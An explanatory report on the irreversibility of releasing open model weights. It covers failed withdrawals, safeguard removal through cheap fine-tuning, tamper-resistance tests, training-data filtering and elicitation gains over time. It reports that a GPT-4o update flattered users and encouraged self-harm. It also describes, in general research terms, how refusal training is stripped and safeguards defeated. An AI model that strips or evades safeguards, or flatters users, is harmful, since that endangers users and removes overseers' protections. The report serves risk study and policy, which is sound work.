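# Open release of AI model weights: an irreversible decision with delayed harms

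## Model weights, open release and the question of timing

A large language model produces text, computer code and other output using a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the model processes vast amounts of text while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares the weights to billions or trillions of dials, whose final settings hold much of what the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and change it.

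An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's leading GPT models, stays on its developer's servers, and users send it requests through an app or a programming interface.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes "open-weight" releases from "open-source" ones, which also include the training data and code so that outsiders can study or repeat the training. Few prominent models qualify as open-source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the standard definition of open source and found that none provided the information about training data that the definition requires. Some licences allow almost any use of the weights, while Kimi K3's requires large companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement. These differences matter less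 for misuse, because a person can run or alter a model with the weights alone, without the training data.

### What a downloader can do

The developer of a hosted model keeps some control over it after launch. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), the developer can monitor requests, limit their number, check who the users are, block any of them and shut down misuse. It can also replace the model with another version without telling anyone, which is inconvenient for a business that has built a product on the old one.

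None of this applies to someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines. Nobody else sees the requests or the answers. The owner can keep the model unchanged for as long as they have the file, or retrain it for any purpose. The same privacy that lets a clinic keep its patient records from outsiders also protects a fraudster.

Downloading a model is easier than running it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors even in compressed form, which cost about $200,000, not including servers and electricity. A small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, with eight billion weights, runs on a personal computer. The hardware needed for a given level of performance also shrinks over time. According to a 2025 analysis in *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, models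 that fit on a consumer graphics card perform as well as the best models from a year or less earlier.

Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company that has downloaded the weights and sells access to them. Such a company can monitor and block its customers much as a developer can. But other companies can offer the same model, so a customer whom one company turns away can try another, or rent machines and load the weights there.

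### Fine-tuning, scaffolding and elicitation

The weights that a developer publishes are a starting point, and people have several ways of getting more out of them.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Harvey, a company that sells software to law firms, fine-tuned Kimi K3 on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. Each had a short instruction like one a senior partner might write, a folder of client documents and a marking scheme. The model attempted the assignments, another model marked the results, and the training algorithm reinforced the behaviour that earned good marks. Harvey used a method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional numbers. The work took two months on about 150 processors.

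The resulting model, Tenet, completed almost twice as many legal tasks as the original on a set kept out of training. The gain was nine percentage points, so the original must have completed only about one task in ten. These are the company's own results, and the score for the unmodified Kimi K3 came from another firm that used a somewhat different test setup, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference. Some developers of hosted models also offer fine-tuning, but they decide what customers may do with it.

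Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. It can change how well a model performs without changing its weights. Kimi K3's published score on a test of long corporate law assignments was 58.8%. It scored 67.5% when Harvey ran it in different scaffolding that let it work on the files directly through a command line. The same scaffolding also helped Claude Fable 5 but made GPT-5.6 Sol slightly worse. A test score therefore describes a model together with its scaffolding, though people usually attribute it to the model alone.

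Elicitation means getting the most out of a given set of weights through better prompts, fine-tuning, scaffolding or more computing at run time. The gains from these methods can add up. Harvey tested several models on the document review that precedes a company merger, in which one task can involve up to 80 million tokens (fragments of words). None of the ordinary setups met more than 43.8% of the marking criteria. Harvey then put GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, into scaffolding that let it search the documents with code and delegate parts of the work to subordinate copies of itself. This setup met 46.1% of the criteria. After fine-tuning inside the scaffolding, the model met 60.1%, largely because it had previously delegated too little of the reading. A tester using the usual tools and the model before fine-tuning would have seen none of this improvement.

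### Who publishes weights, and why

Meta did much to popularize open-weight language models with its Llama series, which began in 2023. By late 2026 the best-known open-weight models came from Chinese developers: Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, in the year to July 2026, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

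American companies also publish weights. OpenAI released an open-weight family, gpt-oss, in August 2025, but offers its most capable models only as hosted services. Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a model for software engineering and office work, on December 1, 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the strongest open-weight model at that time, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best hosted models.

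One reason a company might give away weights that were expensive to make is a shortage of computing capacity. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, it had to stop taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its capacity. American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese laboratories can buy. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve the model on their own machines, and Moonshot can still sell access itself. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Krywko interviewed, described open release as a way to use computing capacity that others have paid for.

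The most common reason users choose open-weight models is cost. Much of the work that businesses give to AI is routine, and the most capable model is an expensive way to do it. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports on a service run by the software company Vercel that passes developers' requests to many different models. The open-weight share of its traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. That same month, Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that such models were still far from the norm in business use of AI, though several executives described experiments with them. Both reports can be right, since Vercel measures the volume of text that passes through its own service, and a few heavy users can change the share substantially.

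Control is another reason. Amazon says that its customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. Some companies worry about depending on a handful of suppliers. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey sent its customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for years before it had its own model, Tenet. An executive at another software company told Kulp of a related fear, that an AI laboratory might one day release a product that competes with its own customers.

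Open weights also allow uses that no large supplier would find worth serving. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. Researchers value openness because they can examine a model's internals and repeat one another's experiments. Lambert, who builds open models and argues for them, adds that many supporters have a political reason, as they do not trust one small group to control such a powerful technology.

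Nobody knows the total value of these benefits. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models and had to argue by analogy from open-source software and open science. The individual cases are still solid enough to show that withholding weights means losing some benefits. Many of these benefits come late. For example, a customer made Tenet only after Moonshot had published Kimi K3.

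### One decision, many years of effects

Harms from an open release can come years later. Before release, a developer can test the model for dangerous abilities, such as help with breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon, and can try to train it to refuse such requests. Afterwards, other people go on finding better prompts, building better scaffolding, fine-tuning the weights and buying faster hardware. The tests cover only what the model could do at the time with the testers' methods, not what people will do with the same file two or five years later.

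Hosted models change over time too, and their testers also miss things. But if a new technique makes a harmless hosted model dangerous, the developer can test it again, add a filter or withdraw it. Open weights, as Özcan and colleagues put it, have "no undo button". A later test may still help people defend against the model, but it comes too late to affect the decision to publish.

Climate science has terms for this kind of situation. A commitment is the part of a future outcome that past actions have already fixed. For example, past greenhouse gas emissions will cause some further sea-level rise even if emissions stop today. The realisation lag is the time between an irreversible act and its effects, such as the delay between those emissions and the rise they cause.

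A developer who publishes model weights may be committing the world to uses that nobody can yet carry out, so a first year without apparent harm would be weak evidence that the release was safe. It would be equally wrong to assume that harm must follow. Unlike ice melting in warm air, damage from a model depends on what people do. It occurs only if someone finds a way to use the model for harm, or uses it carelessly, and the rest of the world has not prepared.

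One way for a developer or a government to decide whether a release is acceptable is to look at capability at release, meaning what the weights can do with the elicitation methods known on the day of publication. The main advantage of this approach is that people can measure that capability. A developer can run the tests, an outsider can repeat them, and a regulator can write a threshold into a rule. This approach also avoids holding a model back because of abilities that may never appear.

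The other answer is eventual capability, the most that the same weights will enable over a stated period as elicitation methods improve. The argument for it is that release is irreversible, so whoever makes the decision should count all its consequences, including those that arrive years later. But eventual capability is a forecast, and a sufficiently cautious forecaster could find a reason to withhold nearly any model. The decision also depends on the period chosen, since a limit of one year and a limit of ten could lead to opposite decisions about the same weights.

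A model's large eventual capability does not by itself determine how much risk its release adds. This added risk, called marginal risk, is measured against what people could already do without the release. By the time people learn to do something dangerous with an old model, another model or source may give them much the same ability. If newer models overtake the old one before anyone has learned to misuse it, the marginal risk may stay small however far its abilities grow. But if methods for misusing it arrive first, a test on release day will have missed most of the danger.

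## Why released weights cannot be recalled and which protections last

The developer of a hosted model can monitor requests, limit their rate, block users, investigate abuse, update the safeguards and discontinue the model, as Toh and Jain point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). It loses all of these powers over any downloaded copy.

### Controls that depend on the server

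Most of these controls begin with monitoring. Suppose a group of fraudsters uses a hosted model to write phishing messages. The developer notices a pattern in the requests, traces it to a set of accounts, closes them and adjusts its filters to catch similar requests. If the group runs downloaded weights on its own machines, the developer doesn't see the requests, so it has no accounts to close and no examples to improve its filters with.

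Even when the messages come to light, the developer may be unable to trace them. A host can put a hidden watermark in everything its model produces, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai. A person who runs the weights can leave the watermark out. That person also faces no rate limits, so only their hardware restricts how much the model can produce in a day.

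The developer of an open-weight model can always publish a corrected version, but the old files stay where they are, and the correction reaches only those who choose to install it. A hospital may install it promptly, but someone exploiting the flaw has good reason to keep using the old version.

Hosted models can also be tampered with. Users find prompts that get around the safeguards, and researchers have removed a hosted model's safety training through the fine-tuning service its developer sold. Toh and Jain reply that a provider can detect such an attack and cut off the customer, while nobody can do that for a downloaded copy. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US government's telecommunications agency, similarly concluded that the release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed".

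In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the open-weight models it released that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) draws this comparison and reports more than three million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month from Hugging Face alone.

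### What a developer can still do

The simplest remaining step is to delete the model's official page and ask hosting sites to remove other people's copies. This affects people who have not yet downloaded the model and would look for it in the obvious place. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends this because halting downloads can slow a model's spread, even though it cannot undo the release. The Institute also suggests publishing a safer replacement so that people lose interest in the old model sooner.

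A developer cannot delete copies stored on other people's private drives, and even very large models are easy to store. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Hosting sites also have to recognise a copy before they can remove it, and people rename models, compress them, merge them with others and fine-tune them. Researchers are developing ways to identify a model's descendants, either by hiding a watermark in the weights or by working out the parent from the weights themselves. Tse and colleagues expect these methods to make anonymous misuse harder, though a determined person can defeat them.

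A licence gives the developer a legal claim against anyone who breaks its terms. To enforce it, the developer must find that person in a country whose courts will hear the case. According to Tse and colleagues, people who upload modified versions of a model also do not reliably keep the original licence's restrictions.

Pressure on cloud companies works best for the largest models, which few people can run at home. A cloud company is easy to identify and has legal and reputational reasons to respond, and if the main providers stop serving a model, many of its users will lose access. Tse and colleagues think the computing power and expertise needed to run and fine-tune the largest models limit their misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. This protection weakens as suitable hardware gets cheaper, and it does little to stop customers who rent bare machines and load the weights themselves.

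### Withdrawals that companies have tried

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that several such torrents soon made the model easy to get.

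Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. In a copyright notice dated March 20, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove the repository llama-dl, which Meta said hosted the model or helped people download it. Most copies of the repository appeared to contain the same material, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

The user affected by the removal sent a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material. Under American copyright law, according to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the content unless the copyright owner goes to court. Meta apparently did not, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, and GitHub put the material back. No court therefore ruled in the dispute on whether a company can own a copyright in weights. The removal also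 had no effect on the torrents, which did not depend on GitHub.

In 2024, Microsoft acted much faster but had little more success. Its researchers published the model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported.

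In October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that its uploader had stripped of safeguards and advertised for cyberattacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same person still had other stripped models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face prohibits models designed for breaking into systems, but a model without safeguards does not necessarily have that purpose. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the result is simply a model that answers questions. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left others.

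Some people now prepare for takedowns. A website called Pirate Face offers open models as torrents. A torrent stops working when nobody online has a complete copy, so the site's promise that its models "can never be taken down" is too strong. But the most downloaded models are the least likely to disappear this way, and a takedown may prompt people to keep a copy.

These cases show that copies survive a withdrawal, but removing the official page may still deter people with little patience or skill. It probably will not stop someone with a serious plan, and those are the users developers worry about most.

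A developer can dependably withdraw a model only before publishing its weights. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then other users got access through Z.ai's servers. Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety tests, so it could have stopped the release at any point before then.

### Why refusal training is shallow

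Since the developer cannot intervene after release, any protection has to be in the model files. Some developers release the model with a separate program that screens requests and answers. This program can prevent accidents and save work for other companies, but whoever runs the model can leave it off.

Refusal training is less durable than it looks, even though it is part of the model. During the main training, the model learns whatever dangerous information its text contains. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples to decline harmful requests, which changes how it responds but leaves most of what it learned in place. One account of fine-tuning, which O'Brien and colleagues quote in the study described below, compares its effect to a thin "wrapper" around the original capabilities. Andrew Arditi, a researcher whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found with colleagues in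 2024 that refusal depended on a small part of a model's internals.

Fine-tuning can therefore restore the earlier behaviour cheaply. Toh and Jain cite work in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama model for less than $200 of computing. A company can also weaken a model's refusals without noticing when it fine-tunes the model on harmless data.

Researchers have proposed dozens of stronger methods for developers to apply after the main training. Some try to make a model forget dangerous material, and others train it against simulated attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such protections hold up by attacking 21 open-weight models in nine ways, using 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama to which other researchers had added defences. An attack counted only if the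 model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal.

Each of the 21 models failed against at least one attack. Their worst results were all above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model complied with harmful requests. The search over settings probably explains part of the contrast with earlier, more hopeful reports. According to Hossain and colleagues, papers on new defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each step being one round of adjustments to the weights. The best of these defences held for only several hundred steps when outsiders attacked them. TamperBench covers defences that make a model refuse, but it did not test models that never learned the dangerous material.

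### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested that alternative. A team from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford removed a subject from the training data, then measured how much hostile fine-tuning it took to teach the model that subject.

The researchers studied biology with a possible connection to weapons. For safety, they worked with proxy knowledge, which is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions, measures such knowledge.

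The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model had compiled this list from about 24,000 scientific documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking and stayed in the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then checked the flagged documents for proxy knowledge. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

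The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. This cut 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage that used more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed about 5% of the documents there. Both versions removed a lot of harmless biology, which the team accepted in order to catch more of the text they wanted to exclude.

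They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered data for comparison. The filtered models matched it on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They scored at about chance on biothreat questions where the model could not compare the possible answers. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice biothreat questions, but circuit breaking, a defence that developers apply after training to scramble a model's processing of harmful material, lowered scores on those questions more than filtering did.

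The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models with the best defences added after training. The team fine-tuned each model on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, for about 10,000 steps, and the filtered ones still had little of the knowledge removed from their training data. Fine-tuning on harmless text from Wikipedia quickly ruined circuit breaking, one of the added defences, but had no effect on the filtered models. One attack on the filtered models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores but failed on the harder form of the questions.

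The main weakness appeared when the team put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about a subject missing from their training. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract. But no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

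How much this matters depends on where the information comes from. If a person could find it with a search engine, the model may add little. The danger is greater when someone has the right documents but lacks the expertise to understand them. With suitable scaffolding, an open-weight model can also search for documents on its own, so it will often have text that its developer kept out of training.

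The team also added false information about biological threats to the training data to try to confuse an attacker's model further. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Where filtering is likely to work

The experiment used small models that could not compete even with others of their size, and it measured factual knowledge through multiple-choice questions. Nobody has publicly shown the same result for a model near the frontier. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but much less well for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. They also note that the filtering attempted for gpt-oss was ineffective. Comparisons are difficult because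 developers seldom publish how much they filtered or how.

Hacking is particularly hard to filter from training data because people who defend computer systems need much the same knowledge as people who attack them, and both need to program well. A developer could hardly remove all of that knowledge and still sell a coding model. It is an open question whether filtering can separate such closely connected abilities.

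The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless named curating the training data, which includes filtering, among the most important methods for reducing the risk of a release. It also put audits with full access to the model among the most important methods, because they measure that risk before the release decision. Auditors with this access can fine-tune the model as an attacker would and see what it can do afterwards. The Institute described its ratings as its technical staff's best guesses, which further research could change. It helped to run Deep Ignorance, so its advice is not independent support for the result, although it also cites a separate Anthropic study in which filtering reduced harmful capabilities and preserved useful ones. The Institute was much less positive about existing fine-tuning methods that aim to resist tampering, since people can undo them in minutes. It also listed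 the option of not publishing the weights of a high-risk model at all.

Tse and colleagues describe early research that tries to confine selected abilities to separate modules during training, so the developer can leave those modules out of the public version. So far this has worked only at small scale.

### Hours of testing and years of exposure

A result such as "10,000 steps" describes how long a safeguard held against particular attacks. Safes are rated similarly, by how many minutes they resist a burglar with certain tools. That rating is useful because an alarm should bring someone before the time runs out. Downloaded weights have no alarm, and an attacker can work on the same copy indefinitely.

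O'Brien and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the equipment, code and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. Their attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which could repeat it about 500 times in a year with different settings. A later version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* estimates that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

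Many people can also try to remove a model's safeguards at the same time, and only one of them has to succeed. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, which others can then run without any special knowledge. To keep working, the safeguards therefore have to withstand the most capable person who attacks them at any time while copies exist.

Attack methods improve too. A safeguard that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against others. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit and think other attacks would probably extract more from their models. Once a model is published, the protection it had on release day is all it has against later attacks.

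The best reason to expect filtering to last is that an attacker needs good training material as well as computing power. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless. Assembling dangerous material would take rare expertise, which cheaper processors do not supply. An attacker who already has such material may also need the model less. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that data could become the main obstacle, but they do not know how much an attacker would need.

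Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them sufficiently burdensome. A safeguard's strength is therefore the amount of data, expertise and computing needed to remove it, and at least the computing will get cheaper while the weights stay the same. Few developers have published even a first estimate of these requirements. According to the later version of Casper and colleagues' paper, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model known to have a published pre-release test of hostile fine-tuning.

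## How the capability of released weights grows

A downloaded copy of a model stays the same for years, while people keep finding better methods of elicitation.

### Getting more from the same file

Changing the prompt requires the fewest resources of any method, and it can greatly improve a model's performance. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had several base models repair faults in real software. Base models have gone through the main training but not the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. One of them, from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, repaired 4% of a sample of 100 faults when it had to write every step in JSON, a strict data format. With the same weights, it repaired 33% when it could write its reasoning as ordinary notes and put only its commands between tags.

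Tools help a language model with tasks it does badly. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can learn to write a request to a calculator, and the surrounding software then inserts the result into its text. Scaffolding can organise a series of such steps. *Hermes* (2024) describes scaffolding for modelling telecommunications networks. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, succeeded at this task in 5% of runs by reasoning alone and in 45% with the full scaffolding, which was published that November.

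People can also ask for many answers and keep the best one. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Real gains are smaller because some problems are too hard for the model however often it tries. One base model that Qin and colleagues tested repaired 7.4% of faults on a single attempt. Eight attempts would have raised this to 46% if every fault had been equally hard, but the actual figure was 24%. Someone also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy if a program can check it and much harder if only an expert can judge it.

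Fine-tuning produces a new copy of the model with changed weights. The results depend heavily on the training material, much of which newer AI models now generate. A developer can have a strong model answer thousands of questions and write out its reasoning, then train an older model on the answers. The older model therefore benefits from progress made long after its release.

### Measuring the gain in training compute

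A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a test of general knowledge. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore measured each improvement by how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

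Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and a new method raises its score on some test. If reaching the higher score without the method would take training compute C′, the method's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the method improved the score on that test as much as using five times the training compute would. The definition assumes that the developer uses the training compute as efficiently as possible in both cases.

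One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Its original training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, and the fine-tuning used roughly a thousandth as much compute. Toolformer beat GPT-3, a much larger model without the tools, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Matching Toolformer on these tests without tools would therefore have taken more compute than that, so the gain, C′/C, is greater than (3.1 × 10²³)/(1.5 × 10²²), or about 20. In translation, the gain was about 1, because Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though one of its tools was a translator.

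Davidson and colleagues examined fourteen methods in this way. On the tests they looked at, most methods improved performance as much as increasing the training compute more than fivefold would, and some as much as increasing it more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some methods added nothing to the cost of running the model, while others made each answer at least 100 times as expensive. A company with millions of users might reject such an expensive method, but a person who needs only one good answer could easily afford it.

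These figures are now three years old, and they were rough to begin with. Davidson and colleagues took the scores from other people's papers, which often compared models from different families, and ran no experiments of their own. The inventors of a method may also choose tests that show it at its best. A compute-equivalent gain can also be large because extra training does little for a particular test, which makes any other improvement look enormous. One estimate came to 1.2 million on a mathematics test, for a model that was fine-tuned on scientific papers and took a majority vote among its answers. Davidson and colleagues thought some of the estimates in that group were implausibly high.

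The measure cannot be used when a method makes a new kind of task possible. For example, scaffolding let GPT-4 plan chemical experiments and run them with laboratory equipment. A language model without scaffolding cannot do this, so there is no baseline score to compare against.

The gains from separate improvements cannot simply be multiplied. AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, combined six improvements in training and in the choice of answers. Together they raised one version's success rate from 6.7% to 12.2%, and nearly all of the increase came from two of them. Davidson and colleagues expected researchers to keep finding and combining new methods, but did not know how large the total gain could be.

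### A month of tinkering or a new method

Some evidence suggests that a developer could realistically find most of these improvements before release. In *Is Open Source the Future of AI?*, Vake, Šinik and colleagues (2025) studied how much other people improved popular models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. They used a public Hugging Face leaderboard that ranked models by their average score on six tests. For each original model, they recorded every fine-tuned version that beat the previous best score and how many days after the original's release it appeared.

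Llama 3 8B improved by more than 10% within a few days. After adjusting for how many versions people had made of each model, Vake and colleagues concluded that the community seems to exhaust most useful approaches in about a month. Mistral 7B and the first Llama kept improving for longer and gained about 15%, while Microsoft's Phi 3 gained very little. If this pattern held generally, a developer who fine-tuned a model intensively for a month before release would see most of what it could ever do.

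The study has several limits. The leaderboard measured knowledge, common sense and school mathematics, but not long tasks with tools and scaffolding. Vake and colleagues left out models merged from several others because they could not tell which original to credit. Most contributors worked with small models that run on ordinary computers. Their interest also shifted whenever a well-known company released a new model, so some models may have stopped improving because people stopped working on them. The newest models in the data date from 2024, before outsiders had learned how to train models that reason at length.

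Llama 3.1 405B shows why that last limit matters. When Meta released it in July 2024, there was no public recipe for teaching a model to write long chains of reasoning in which it checks and corrects itself. OpenAI presented such a model, o1, that September but kept the method secret. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities, and by February a public set of 1,000 worked examples could teach a model to reason this way. Seven months after the release of Llama 3.1 405B, anyone with enough hardware could try to turn it into a reasoning model at little cost. A tester using the public methods of July 2024 could not have done this.

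A careful tester could have guessed the direction of this improvement, but hardly its size or date. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues had already described Orca, a small model that learned from detailed explanations written by GPT-4. They pointed out that this method could not improve the largest models, because it needed a more capable model as a teacher. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the strongest models of its day, but a suitable teacher appeared a few months after its release.

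The one-month finding and the Llama example are therefore compatible. People took roughly a month to try the methods they already knew on a new model. When somebody invents a better method, people can apply it to the same weights.

### Teaching older models to reason

In *s1*, a project led from Stanford University, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and an answer to each. They then chose 1,000 questions for difficulty, variety and quality. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had released in September 2024, on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

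The researchers also found a simple way to make the model think for longer. When it was about to stop reasoning and answer, their software kept it from stopping and added the word "Wait" to its reasoning. The model then continued and often corrected a mistake. When the software did this too many times, the model began to repeat itself.

The main test was the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems for strong high-school students. The original Qwen model solved 8 of them. After fine-tuning it solved 15, and with the added "Wait" it solved 17. On PhD-level science questions, its score rose from 49% to 60%.

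Much of this ability was probably in the weights already. Only 54% of the 1,000 training solutions were correct, so the model is unlikely to have learned much mathematics from them. It seems to have learned to work through a problem at length using mathematics it had already learned. Even when the team asked the original model each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, it scored lower than the fine-tuned version. Someone who relied on repeated sampling to find the model's limits would have underestimated them.

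More examples brought further gains. DeepSeek made smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning versions of Qwen and Llama on R1's answers. One of these, a Qwen model the same size as the Stanford team's, learned from 800,000 examples and solved 73% of the AIME problems. Mathematical ability may also be unusually easy to improve. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a report by Nvidia, found that programming scores kept rising as the company increased the number of examples from 25,000 to 736,000, with no sign of levelling off.

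Two groups retrained Llama 3.1 405B, both using far more than 1,000 examples. One of them, Nous Research, released its version as Hermes 4 in August 2025, thirteen months after the original. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of about five million examples, 3.5 million of them with written reasoning. Training the largest model took 71,616 processor-hours, or about 16 days on the group's 192 Nvidia B200 processors. It scored 81.9% on the 2024 AIME with reasoning switched on and 11.4% with it switched off. The difference shows how much the result depended on reasoning, but it doesn't measure the improvement over Meta's original, because both scores come from the retrained model.

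Nvidia changed the model more drastically. Its engineers removed or shrank parts of the network until 253 billion of the 405 billion weights remained, then trained it on 153 billion tokens of text to repair the damage. That alone raised its score on a set of 500 competition problems from 69.6% to 80.4%. They then trained it on R1's written reasoning, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training rewards good answers. Nvidia reported that this last step let the model surpass R1. In April 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the finished model as the most intelligent open model, nine months after Meta had published the original weights.

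Work on the older weights continued. That December, *SCALE* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B and three Qwen2.5 models on 800 new reasoning examples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey published in August 2026, describes s1.1, for which the Stanford team kept its recipe but replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's. The share of correct solutions in the training set rose to 63%, and Muennighoff and colleagues call the resulting model better than their first.

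Fine-tuning can also improve models that already reason well, at least on specialised work. In 2026, Harvey improved Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on legal tasks by fine-tuning them.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 improved so much because their developers had not trained them to reason at length. OpenAI had already trained the two gpt-oss models to do this when it released them in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how much more capable a hostile user could make them. They applied the company's best training methods to the larger model (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

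Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who knew machine learning well, had good training software, could collect specialised data and could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which only slightly reduced its general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, giving it a web browser and, for hacking, a command line.

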